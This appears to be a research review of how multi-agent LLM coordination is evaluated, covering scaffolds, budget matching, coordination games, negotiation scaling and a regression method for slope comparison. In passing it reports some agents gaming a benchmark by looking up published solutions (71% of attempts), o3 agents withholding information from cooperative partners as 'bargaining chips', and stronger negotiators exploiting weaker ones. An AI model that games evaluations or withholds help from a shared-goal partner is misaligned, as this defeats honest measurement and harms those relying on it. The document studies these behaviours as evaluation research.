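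A formula with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents provides most of the predictive power, reaching 0.360. The full formula adds 16 parameters, including measures of how much the agents communicate and repeat each other's work, and gains only 0.013. The study found no clear interaction between general capability and the number of messages per turn (*p* = 0.46), so it gives little reason to think that more capable models make better use of communication, though its data may be too noisy to rule this out.

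Predicting which structure will do best is easier than predicting a score, and the formula picked the best structure in 87% of held-out configurations. But on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each of three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. The three models have the same general capability score, yet the gain from the best team was 6.7% for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for each Gemini model.

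### More information or better coordination?

Extra iterations can also give a team more information. On Finance Agent, an agent can use an extra iteration to search for another document. If the team then gives a better answer, the evaluator can't tell whether coordination or the extra documents helped.

If two teams differ in their tools, the documents they retrieve or the length of their transcripts as well as in their structure, the scores alone can't show that coordination made the difference. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), Ao and colleagues (2026) showed that this problem affects many comparisons. A clean comparison has to fix the outside information and the communication budget, and vary only the structure.

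This is harder in tests where each agent has only part of the information. In the maze test, a message that reveals three missing cells gives the partner new information and helps the pair agree on a route. A larger message budget therefore gives the agents more information as well as more chances to agree on a route.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to keep information constant across five team structures in an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The teams forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all of which resolved after the model's training data ended. Every team used the same model, tools and prompt template, with the same cap on the length of each output and no web search.

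The paper is less clear about whether the total budget was fixed. According to the abstract, total computation varied between structures, and the researchers reported it as a result. But according to the introduction, the token budget per question was constant. If the abstract is right, some structures could produce longer transcripts than others, which is one of the differences Ao and colleagues warn about. Without web search, though, longer transcripts would contain more of the model's own reasoning but no new facts about the world.

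To compare the forecasts, the researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A lower score is better, and it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. If a team gives many questions a 70% chance of yes and only half resolve that way, its reliability term is high, and higher is worse. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions with different outcomes, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Two structures can have the same total score but make different kinds of error.

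Three of the researchers' five predictions about these errors were right. Two of the five structures offered the best combinations of accuracy and cost. A structure that aligned agents on a consensus showed the clearest sign of differing from the others, but no pairwise difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present the study as a first trial of the method, and it can't show a scaling trend because it tested only one model. It does show that the effect of structure is hard to detect with 100 questions once the most obvious differences in information are removed.

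### Why no way of matching budgets is neutral

An evaluator who wants a fair comparison still has to decide what to make equal. This example adds a medium model to the small and large ones from the earlier example. The lengths and prices are also invented.

| Model | Messages needed | Tokens per message | Total tokens | Price per 1,000 tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14 | 200 | 2,800 | 1 cent | 2.8 cents |
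| Medium | 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Large | 8 | 300 | 2,400 | 10 cents | 24 cents |

Only the large model succeeds with a cap of 10 messages, only the medium one with a cap of 2,000 tokens, and only the small one with a cap of 4 cents. Each cap gives every model the same budget, but how success varies with model size depends on whether messages, tokens or spending is capped.

The same problem affects comparisons of team structures. If ten agents each send a direct message to every other agent, one round takes 90 messages. If nine agents report to a coordinator that replies to each, a round takes 18. Giving both teams the same number of rounds lets the first send five times as many messages, while giving both 90 messages allows the coordinator's team five rounds and the other team one.

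An equal token limit isn't neutral either, because evaluators can count tokens in different ways. When one of the ten agents broadcasts a 100-token message, the other nine read 900 tokens in total. A limit on written tokens counts only 100 tokens for this broadcast, while a limit on all tokens counts 1,000, so broadcasting uses it up quickly.

Systems with the same step limit can use very different numbers of tokens. In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave three multi-agent systems the same model and up to 20 steps for each household task in a text-based game. Their own system, PatchBoard, used 45,500 tokens per successful task, while LangGraph used 368,300. Part of this gap is due to LangGraph's lower success rate, which was 30.8% compared with PatchBoard's 84.6%. If the figures include the tokens spent on failures, LangGraph used about three times as many tokens per attempt.

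The right limit depends on the purpose of the test. A company with a fixed budget may want to compare systems at equal cost. A researcher studying whether models can coordinate at all may prefer a loose limit, or several limits to see whether the trend persists. Equal-cost comparisons also have a drawback for research, because a provider can change the ranking by changing its prices.

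## Do more capable models coordinate better when nobody tells them how?

Some tests give agents the rules and a shared goal but no role script, so the agents have to work out who should do what, or how a partner will read a signal. These tests still have scaffold effects because someone writes the prompt, but a script can't supply most of the coordination. In some of these tests a stronger model does much worse than a weaker one, while in others scores rise with capability.

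### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Hayler and colleagues used very small games so that a failure would have few possible causes. In one, Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side, and Bob has to guess which it is. They share all rewards and penalties. Alice moves first and has four options.

| Alice's choice | Immediate reward | What Bob learns |
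|---|---|---|
| End the game | 1 | Nothing, because the game is over |
| Remove the wall | −5 | Which animal it is |
| Turn on the light | 0 | The light is on |
| Leave the light off | 0 | The light is off |

Bob then guesses, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess for 0.5.

Two players who had agreed that "on" means cat would score 10 every time. The opposite convention would work just as well, so strangers have no reason to prefer either. If Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability *p*, the expected reward is:

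$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

With an unknown partner, *p* is 0.5, so using the light earns 0 points on average. Removing the wall subtracts 5 points and lets Bob earn 10, for a guaranteed total of 5. Alice should therefore use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her convention. The prompt gave the agents all the payoffs, explained how the researchers would pair them, and told them to aim for a high score in cross-play.

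### Which models chose the safe option?

Each model played Alice 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it. When these two played Bob and had only the light to go on, they declined to guess, which is also the best choice. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has about a trillion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as Qwen3-14B.

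In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one convention, but used "on" for cat, reasoning that the first signal usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought it natural for a light to warn of a dog. Gemini's habit worked with a copy of itself, so it could score higher than a cautious model in self-play but lower in cross-play.

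The effect of reasoning effort (how much a model may reason before it answers) varied between models. The table shows how often, in per cent, three newer models removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 6 | 11 |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. It seems to have hurt the older GPT-5 mini, whose average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. According to Hayler and colleagues, extra reasoning made the smaller models more likely to imagine that they shared a convention with their partner. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 have standard errors of about 1, which are too large to establish a trend.

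Newer models weren't consistently better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, but Grok 4.5 removed it more often than Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is the score it would get by always removing the wall.

These results are good evidence that greater capability doesn't guarantee the safe choice, but weaker evidence about size, because Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking are only two models and differ in more than parameter count. Cat and Dog also tests one narrow skill, recognising that no convention exists. In a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, smaller models did worse. The researchers also cite a study of full Hanabi in which stronger models had higher cross-play scores, although the best agents had a program to make deductions for them. Hanabi requires planning and memory as well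 as coordination, and larger models may do better mainly because they are better at planning and memory.

### New words for the same game

If a model understood the payoffs in Cat and Dog, renaming the signals wouldn't change how it played. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light. GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B sometimes ended the game for 1 point instead, and did so more often when the researchers translated the game into German. The two small models may therefore have found the right answer partly because they were generally cautious, which happened to suit the original wording.

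A single sentence about the partner had a larger effect. When told that the other player was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. It now turned on the light for both animals, so there was no convention for the copy to share. Leaving the wall in place could have been sensible otherwise, because a copy might have the same idea of the natural convention. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from removing the wall over 95% of the time to about half the time when they saw a dog, and coordination got worse.

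The researchers also tested "code agents", in which a model writes a program for both roles in advance instead of choosing each move. Programs scored 9.75 on average when one program played both roles, 2.41 when the roles came from separate runs of the same model, and −0.51 when they came from different models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored −7.50 with programs from its own separate runs, though in only three pairings. Some programs matched cat with "on" because each comes first in its pair. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat.

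Shared habits of this kind can also help. Another game had two conventions worth 10 points each and a safe option worth 8. Programs from different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them paired the letter A with card 1 and C with card 2. The same habit hurt coordination in an older version of the game, where only the reverse pairing earns the full 10 points and the average was 6.48.

### When helping costs nothing

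Agents in Cat and Dog might fail because they can't talk to each other. In the information-sharing game that Yadav and colleagues used, agents can send as many messages as they like, but o3 still reached only 17% of optimal group performance, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini. o3-mini also finished more tasks than o3 in runs of 10 and 30 rounds, and in groups of 20.

Across the eight models, performance had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.16) with general capability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong trend in either direction. The evidence for the reversal between o3 and o3-mini is much stronger, because the gap is far larger than the variation between runs.

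When a program took over one side of the exchange, the results suggested poor cooperation rather than poor competence in both o3 and o3-mini. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern, scoring 95.3% when the program fulfilled requests and 18.6% when the program issued them. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 14.4% and 30.1% in the same two conditions, which suggests a lack of competence. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the eight models, scored 89.2% and 99.1%.

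The private notes that agents wrote each round support this diagnosis for o3 but not for o3-mini. A search for words about withholding or leverage matched 39.3% of o3's notes, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading. The low rate for o3-mini fits the earlier suggestion that the automated requests changed how its agents behaved.

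Yadav and colleagues then varied the setup. One version added a three-step protocol to the instructions: agents were to ask for everything they needed, send what others asked for, and submit tasks as soon as they were ready. Another kept the original instructions but paid agents a small bonus for each piece they shared. The table gives scores as a percentage of perfect play. Scores in the last two columns are calculated from the number of completed tasks.

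| Model | Original instructions | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 76.9 | 67.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Adding three short instructions changed the models' ranking, moving DeepSeek-R1 from fourth place to a virtual tie for first and GPT-5-mini above Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions narrowed the gap between o3 and o3-mini only from 33.5 to 32.3 points, while the bonus narrowed it to 11.3. This is consistent with o3 being able to do what the task required but tending not to. Because the bonus changes the payoffs, however, its effect can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

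The information shown in the prompt also mattered. Each agent could see the others' revenue. When the researchers hid this, along with public messages and the agent's own earlier notes, GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled and o3-mini's rose by 29%. Claude Sonnet 4's average output fell by 15%, though its runs varied widely. Even without a role script, a test can affect how agents treat each other through the information it shows them.

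### Two programmers on one codebase

Experiments with games don't show whether the same problems occur in ordinary work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping parts of the code. The agents could message each other at any time, and nobody gave them roles or a procedure. Each worked on its own copy of the code and could not see the other's edits. A program then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features.

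Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. The two Qwen models lost less by working in pairs, but they also did much worse alone. A model that solves 10% of tasks alone can lose at most 10 points by working in a pair, while one that solves 50% can lose 50. The larger loss for stronger models therefore doesn't show that they are worse at coordinating.

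Letting agents message each other didn't significantly raise success, even though they spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. It did reduce merge conflicts, where both agents change the same lines. In one failed run, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so their changes merged but the software didn't work.

Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't. The plan may have prevented conflicts, or more capable pairs may have been more likely to start with a plan. In the rare runs where agents coordinated well, some divided the work themselves and confirmed the division before starting.

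The researchers examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had said it was doing, 32% to broken commitments, and 26% to poor communication. They suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers teach models to distrust claims the models can't check, but an agent with no access to its partner's code has to rely on such claims. This is speculation, but it is one way that better training for solo work could make teamwork harder.

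The gap between two agents and a single agent also reflects the scaffold as well as the models, because the scaffold keeps the two agents' copies of the code separate. A single agent sees all of its own edits. Two agents who could read each other's work might lose much less.

### Separate scores for competence and coordination

A lightly scripted test can give a clearer answer if it scores individual work and joint work separately. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 models in ALEM, a large survival game. Agents explore, mine, build and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act at the same moment, and in others one agent must quickly finish what another started. Each agent has a speciality, but any agent can try any job. At the hardest level, non-specialists succeed 10% of the time at jobs that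 specialists always complete.

The table shows results for teams of identical models at the hardest level, with each kind of reward given as a percentage of its maximum. The two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, ran at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Basic tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
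| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Models that did better on basic tasks generally coordinated better too. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between basic-task and coordination scores is 0.67. The largest Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.5 models also coordinated better than the smallest in their families. GPT-5.4 was an exception, and without it the correlation is 0.86. It came second on basic tasks but well behind much smaller models on coordination, which supports Tessera and colleagues' conclusion that competence at individual tasks doesn't guarantee coordination.

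This pattern is the best evidence here that more capable models coordinate better without a detailed role script, but it has two weaknesses. First, agents must find and reach a rock before they can mine it together, so part of the trend in the second column may come from the skills measured in the first. Second, the scaffold helped agents coordinate. It described nearby joint tasks and their requirements, listed teammates' specialities, and let agents message each other. Of the features the researchers removed, messaging contributed most to coordination.

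### Why do stronger models do better in negotiations?

The clearest upward trends come from negotiation. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. There were three types of game, in which agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a public budget. Joint efficiency, the share of the possible total benefit that the agents achieved, rose with capability. Like Yadav and colleagues, they measured capability by users' votes, but they tested about four times as many models.

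These are *mixed-motive* games, in which agents gain from reaching a good agreement but disagree about how to share the benefit. Suppose two agents are dividing a book and a lamp. The first values the book at 8 and the lamp at 2, while the second values them at 3 and 7. The best division gives the first agent the book and the second the lamp, for a total of 15. If the first agent takes both, the total is 10, so joint efficiency is 67%. In a shared-goal task like Cat and Dog, both agents receive the same reward, so they have nothing to bargain over.

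Zhang and colleagues found that more capable negotiators reached better divisions and also claimed more for themselves. As the gap in capability grew, stronger agents took more of the benefit from weaker ones, and play turned from fair to exploitative at a point within the range of current models. Differences in capability had a steadier effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Replacing one agent with a more capable model may therefore increase the total benefit but leave the other side worse off.

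*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining with nine models, found a similar rise in efficiency, from 91.0% for the lowest tier of models to 96.4% for the middle and 98.9% for the top. Capability accounted for about 66% of the variation in efficiency that the experiment produced. More capable agents took more rounds because they rejected early offers and looked for better ones, so a tight limit on rounds could have hidden part of their advantage. Extra reasoning at test time raised efficiency only when delay carried a cost, and Zhang and colleagues found no reliable gain from it.

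Stronger models do better when their interests conflict than when they align. One likely reason is that a negotiation lets agents settle what they will do by making offers, and when an offer is refused, they know to try again. In Cat and Dog, agents discover a misunderstanding only after they have lost 10 points. Another likely reason is that selfishness does less harm in a negotiation. An agent that holds out for a better deal may still reach an efficient one, but in the information-sharing game the same habit blocks a partner's work. o3's talk of bargaining chips would have been reasonable in a negotiation, but in that game there was nothing to bargain over.

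The negotiation results show that more capable models can find better agreements when the rules provide for offers and replies. They give little evidence of whether such models would settle on the same convention without that structure, or share information freely if they had the same goal.

### What is a scripted trend worth?

Scores in *Collab-Overcooked* rose with model size when the prompts explained how to collaborate, but a later workshop study reported that the trend did not hold without that explanation. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which result is more informative about coordination.

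Hayler and colleagues object to earlier tests that used specialised scaffolds because independently built agents won't have the same script. For example, two delivery robots from different companies may meet in a corridor, and neither company can write the other's prompt. Khatua and colleagues go further, arguing that protocols imposed from outside "mask rather than solve the underlying coordination problem". On this view, a trend that appears only when agents have a script mainly reflects how well they follow scripts.

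But many deployed teams do have one designer. Hayler and colleagues cite the coding software Cursor, where agents based on different companies' models work together. Cursor's developer can still give them all the same instructions. For such a company, a scripted test is the realistic one. It needs to know whether a larger model will do better with its script, and has little practical reason to care whether the same model could manage without one.

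Their example from the road is also less straightforward than it seems. Two self-driving Waymo cars stopped at a narrow passage because each was yielding to the other. Their common design didn't prevent the problem and may have caused it, since identical cars tend to yield at the same time. They lacked a rule for breaking the tie, which a shared script could easily supply.

A second objection to unscripted tests is that removing instructions can leave the task underspecified, so a low score may mean that the agent couldn't have known what the evaluator wanted. This objection is fair only if the agent couldn't have worked out the missing instruction from what remained. In the information-sharing game it could, because sending a partner what it needs follows from the goal of maximising group revenue. In Cat and Dog, the safe choice follows from the payoffs and the fact that the partner is a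 stranger. But an agent can't work out by reasoning alone that a program accepts requests only inside a particular pair of brackets. Hayler and colleagues applied a similar standard when they left one game out of their main results because success depended on both players happening to choose the same arbitrary cell in a grid.

The evidence doesn't suggest that missing instructions explain most failures. The code agents adopted incompatible conventions even though their prompt warned that coordination often fails for this reason. Khatua and colleagues got only marginal improvements from better prompts. The main exception is the information-sharing game, where the three-step protocol nearly doubled the scores of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Defenders of unscripted tests can reply that this protocol only spelled out what the goal already implied, so a competent partner shouldn't have needed it.

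### Shared principles instead of a shared script

Hayler and colleagues suggest that independent developers could agree on a few general principles for all their agents without agreeing on a script for any particular task. They call a statement of these principles a *coordination-friendly definition*. In the version they wrote by hand, they tell an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, or on a division of roles that the players could swap.

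The researchers tested it on pairs of identical models. In the table, a failure is a score at or below the threshold they set for each game.

| Game | Model | Score without → with principles | Failures without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 → 5.00 | 53% → 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% |
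| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Fragile bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% |
| Fragile bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 → −13.7 | 10% → 10% |

In Cat and Dog, the principles made both models take the safe option every time. They also worked in cross-play, where Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every pairing, with five games per pairing. Worked examples from other games did not achieve this.

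The principles also changed the apparent effect of reasoning effort. Without them, GPT-5 mini's score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 to 0.86 as effort increased, but with them it rose from 4.47 to 4.92. An evaluator could conclude that reasoning harms coordination or that it helps slightly, depending on whether the prompt includes this short passage.

The principles did harm in the ten-round signalling game, where agents can try a signal in one round, see from the reward whether the partner read it as intended, and use the resulting convention in later rounds. With the principles in their prompts, agents took the safe 5 points every round, which lowered Grok's score by nearly half. On the fragile bridge, which collapses if both agents stay on it too long, Grok's agents had fewer disasters but more often waited for each other indefinitely. Overall, failures became less common in six of nine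 games for Grok and five of nine for GPT-5.2. Code agents benefited much less. The principles closed their gap between self-play and cross-play in only two games, one of them Cat and Dog, where their average cross-play score rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

The handwritten principles also fit Cat and Dog suspiciously well, since they forbid arbitrary conventions like its two light signals. To test a less tailored text, the researchers had one language model propose and revise principles, and kept those that helped programs from separate runs of Grok 4.1 Fast play together in two of the games. The result was a single sentence that begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It outperformed the handwritten version when Grok chose its moves directly, and modestly improved cross-play between programs from different models. Neither version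 improved scores in the small Hanabi game, where players need to agree on what a hint means and have no equally good option that works without that agreement.

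## How can a trend be tested for dependence on the scaffold?

An evaluator can test whether a scaling trend depends on the scaffold by running the same models on the same tasks with several scaffolds and checking whether the slope changes. The evaluator can easily change more than the scaffold by accident. Detecting a difference between slopes also takes many more runs than detecting a difference between two scores.

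### The steps

1. State the claim and predict which way the results should go.
2. List the choices that the scaffold makes for the agents.
3. Build variants that range from fully scripted to open. Change one choice at a time, then several together.
4. Give the agents the same information about the task in every variant.
5. Run every model with every variant.
6. Repeat runs with nothing changed.
7. Compare the slopes and the rankings of the models across variants.

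A company that wants to know whether a larger model will do better with its own script can test that script alone, but a claim about models in general needs to be tested with several scaffolds. The general claim is also harder to support. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold on nine benchmarks had an estimated reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means that new tasks of the same kind would give the same ranking. Rankings of the models themselves, which also have to hold with new scaffolds, had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84.

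An evaluator can start the list of choices from an existing taxonomy. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) identifies 12 dimensions on which the source code of coding agents differs, such as whether the user or the model controls the next step. *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) covers software for building teams of agents. Its list includes what controls the order of work, which agents can reach each other, how messages travel, what each agent remembers, and whether the agents share an environment.

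Orogat and colleagues found that such choices could lower success on coordination tasks from above 90% to below 30% in large groups. They conclude that the framework matters more than model quality. But they kept the model fixed when they tested coordination, so we can't tell from their results which matters more, or whether a better model would depend less on the framework.

### Why change choices one at a time and together?

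Suppose the script for a cooking game can name a leader, describe a workflow, do both, or do neither. The success rates for these four variants are invented and are all for one model.

| Variant | Names a leader | Describes a workflow | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full script | Yes | Yes | 64% |
| No workflow | Yes | No | 62% |
| No leader | No | Yes | 60% |
| Open | No | No | 20% |

The agents need one of the two instructions but not both, because either one tells them who should start. An evaluator who tried only the first three variants would therefore conclude that neither instruction matters much. An evaluator who tried only the full script and the open variant would see a large effect but not know which instruction to credit.

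Deleting an instruction also shortens the prompt, which might help a small model that struggles with long ones. This can be checked with an extra variant that replaces the deleted text with irrelevant text of the same length. If performance breaks down in the open variant, automating one side of the communication can help show which agent's part is failing.

### What has to stay the same?

Every variant should explain the rules, the goal and the exact form of any command, because agents can't deduce these. The communication budget should stay the same unless it is what's being tested, although no way of matching budgets is neutral.

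A scaffold can score poorly because it is badly connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a comparison of three scaffolds for coding agents, cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The researchers also had to discard some of their own early runs because the DeepSeek and Qwen models, when given web access, looked up the published solution in 71% of attempts. Those runs no longer tested whether the agents could solve the task.

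In a coordination test, the equivalent mistake would be to show agents their partner's planned actions in the scripted variant but not in the open one. A lower score in the open variant might then be due entirely to hiding the plans rather than removing the script.

### Why repeat runs with nothing changed?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same setup can give different results from one run to the next. *What Does a Harness Buy?* measured this variation with reruns. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Most of the apparent effect of the scaffold on individual tasks was therefore noise. Exceptions included a 14-point lead for one scaffold over another with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, based on two runs of each.

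With few tasks, the noise can be large. Zhang and colleagues, who also studied ComtradeBench, tested models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But Claude Sonnet's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks, when it was rerun with the same scaffold. A two-task difference between scaffolds could therefore be noise.

### A model of the slopes

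A regression can compare the slopes while allowing for the difficulty of each task. If every run ends in success or failure, a suitable formula is:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}) = a + b\log_2(\text{size}) + c_s + d_s\log_2(\text{size}) + u_t$$

The logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about −1.1 at 25%. Size is in billions of parameters, *s* stands for the scaffold and *t* for the task. The evaluator picks one scaffold as the reference and sets its *c* and *d* to zero.

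| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | Log-odds of success for a model with 1 billion parameters, using the reference scaffold on an average task |
| *b* | How much each doubling of model size adds with the reference scaffold |
| *c*<sub>s</sub> | How much scaffold *s* helps or hurts a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with the reference |
| *d*<sub>s</sub> | How much more or less each doubling adds with scaffold *s* than with the reference |
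| *u*<sub>t</sub> | How much easier or harder task *t* is than average |

The slope for scaffold *s* is *b* + *d*<sub>s</sub>. If every *d*<sub>s</sub> is zero, each scaffold shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, and the trend has the same slope with every scaffold. If the *d*<sub>s</sub> differ, the trend depends on the scaffold. The evaluator tests this by fitting the formula with and without the *d*<sub>s</sub> terms and checking whether the terms improve the fit by more than chance would.

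If every tested model has more than 1 billion parameters, *c*<sub>s</sub> describes a model smaller than any in the data. Subtracting the average log<sub>2</sub>(size) from each model's log<sub>2</sub>(size) makes *c*<sub>s</sub> describe a medium-sized model instead, without changing the slopes.

The formula also assumes that models differ only in size. Models can perform better or worse than expected for their size, and a thousand runs of four models still cover only four sizes. A more careful analysis adds a term for each model and one for each pairing of model and scaffold. Without these terms, the analysis will understate the uncertainty in the slopes.

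If the models come from different companies, size may be a poor way to order them. The evaluator can then treat each model as its own category and ask whether some scaffolds suit some models better than others. *MedicalHarness* (2026) takes this approach, dividing the variation in scores into parts for the model, the scaffold, their interaction and repeated runs. In *Harness-Bench*, the interaction for one pairing is the difference between its score and what the two averages predict:

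$$I_{ms} = Q_{ms} - Q_m - Q_s + Q$$

Here *Q*<sub>ms</sub> is the score of model *m* with scaffold *s*, *Q*<sub>m</sub> and *Q*<sub>s</sub> are the averages for that model and that scaffold, and *Q* is the average of all scores. Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8 points across seven scaffolds, the scaffold Goose averages 62.5 across ten models, and the overall average is 65.0. Without an interaction, the pairing would score about 50.3, but it scores 25.9, so its interaction is −24.4 points. Each combination ran only once, so this doesn't show how much a rerun would change the result, but a gap that large across 274 tasks is very unlikely to be chance.

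### Why also show percentages?

Percentages are compressed near 0 and 100, and log-odds correct for this. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use log-odds in *Just a Wrapper?*, an analysis of leaderboard data, because a rise from 94% to 95% often takes more improvement than a one-point rise in the middle of the scale. In log-odds, the rise from 94% to 95% is almost five times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%.

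Log-odds can also mislead. A rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, though it adds only one success per hundred attempts instead of 17. That difference matters to someone who wants working agents. If a model never succeeds, its log-odds are minus infinity, and the regression gives little information about its slope. A table of percentages makes such floor effects obvious.

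An interaction in log-odds doesn't reveal its cause either. In the invented task with five handoffs, the regression would find different slopes with and without the script, even though the models had the same underlying skills in both conditions.

### Four models and three scaffolds

The following invented example has four models and three scaffolds, with 50 runs for each combination. The upper part of the table gives success rates. The slopes come from a least-squares straight-line fit that ignores differences between tasks.

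| Model size | Full script | Short script | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 8B | 40% | 28% | 24% |
| 16B | 64% | 44% | 18% |
| 32B | 82% | 56% | 22% |
| Points per doubling | 21.0 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Log-odds per doubling | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

With the full script as the reference, *b* is 0.97, and *d* is −0.33 for the short script and −0.84 for the open variant. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 2.6 with the full script, 1.9 with the short script and 1.1 in the open variant. The slopes differ by up to 0.84 in log-odds, or about 19 percentage points per doubling. An evaluator would report a strong scaling trend using only the full script but almost none using only the open variant.

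*Kendall's τ* measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order under both scaffolds minus the number in the opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. Four models form six pairs. All six pairs are in the same order under the full and short scripts, so τ is 1. In the open variant, the 8B model moves ahead of both the 16B and the 32B model, so four pairs agree and two disagree, and τ is 0.33.

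The difference in slope is better established than the difference in ranking. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the open variant's *d* is about −1.29 to −0.39, which excludes zero. The 8B model beats the 32B model in the open variant by only one success in 50 runs, so the new ranking could easily be due to chance. The interval for the short script's *d* is −0.76 to 0.10, which includes zero, so it is unclear from these data whether its slope differs from that of the full script.

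### How many runs are enough?

In *Collab-Overcooked*, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 64% of 50 runs at the easiest level. If the runs are independent, the standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{50}} \approx 0.068$$

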